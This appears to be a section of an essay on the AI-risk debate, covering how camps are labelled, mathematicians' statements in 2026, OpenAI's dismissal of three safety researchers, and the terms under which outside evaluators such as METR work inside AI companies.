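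"Denier" is worse, because people know it from arguments about climate change, where it means someone who rejects well-established evidence. Scientists have measured the Earth's temperature, but nobody has measured how superintelligence behaves, so it is unfair to call someone a denier for doubting that it will kill everyone. Gowers mentions climate deniers only to criticise the habit of repeating an objection without looking up the standard reply. That criticism is fair, and he admits that he used to do this about AI.

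Klainerman cites Shyam Sankar, who attributes much of the alarm about AI to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Sankar compares people who claim authority on the basis of forecasts about the distant future to Lenin's vanguard. The comparison might be a reasonable warning about who should hold power, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is.

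A plain description, such as "researchers who expect a sudden takeoff", shows which researchers belong together better than a nickname does, because it identifies the claim in dispute. People who defend labels usually argue that the camps exist whatever anyone calls them. This is partly true, and readers need to know which researchers share sources and employers to avoid counting one opinion many times.

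The mathematicians of September 2026 would be hard to sort into camps. Tao signed the medallists' declaration, while Gowers and Tsimerman did not, although both now have roles at an institute for AI safety. Five days later, 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society about how worried people should be about the speed of AI development, as Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Tao supported this letter but could not sign it, because people who had worked with the AI industry were excluded. That rule makes the letter harder to dismiss as company hype, but it also excludes some of the people who know AI best. Gowers wrote that he did not want to join "some opposing camp" and feared that mathematicians might become bitterly divided.

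### Protecting dissent

Outsiders learn much of what they know about unreleased models from AI companies' employees, so they need those employees to be free to speak. In September, Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning while still working at the company. In October, OpenAI's treatment of three of its researchers raised doubts about whether its staff were as free to speak.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes the open letter in which the three denied the allegation a week later. They feared that the way people inside and outside OpenAI had discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

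*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that this was a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

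Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people who disclosed similar material for commercial reasons.

The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was right, because people who are unsure what they are allowed to say have a reason to tell evaluators less. Suppose 100 employees are worried about a model and 50 of them would normally say so. If only 10 now speak up, there are 40 fewer warnings even though nobody is less worried. Silence from OpenAI's staff would therefore be weak evidence that their concerns had eased.

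Outside evaluators can make up for some of this if they are free to publish. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

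These terms are a clear improvement on METR's six-day visit to OpenAI in the summer, but they still leave the companies with a good deal of control. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank cannot send them away. An agreed scope might also leave out the most worrying question. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields. At the rate METR measured, time horizons double in under four months, so a report published four months late may describe models that have already fallen far behind. Evaluators could help readers judge such reports by marking every redaction and listing what they asked to see but could not.
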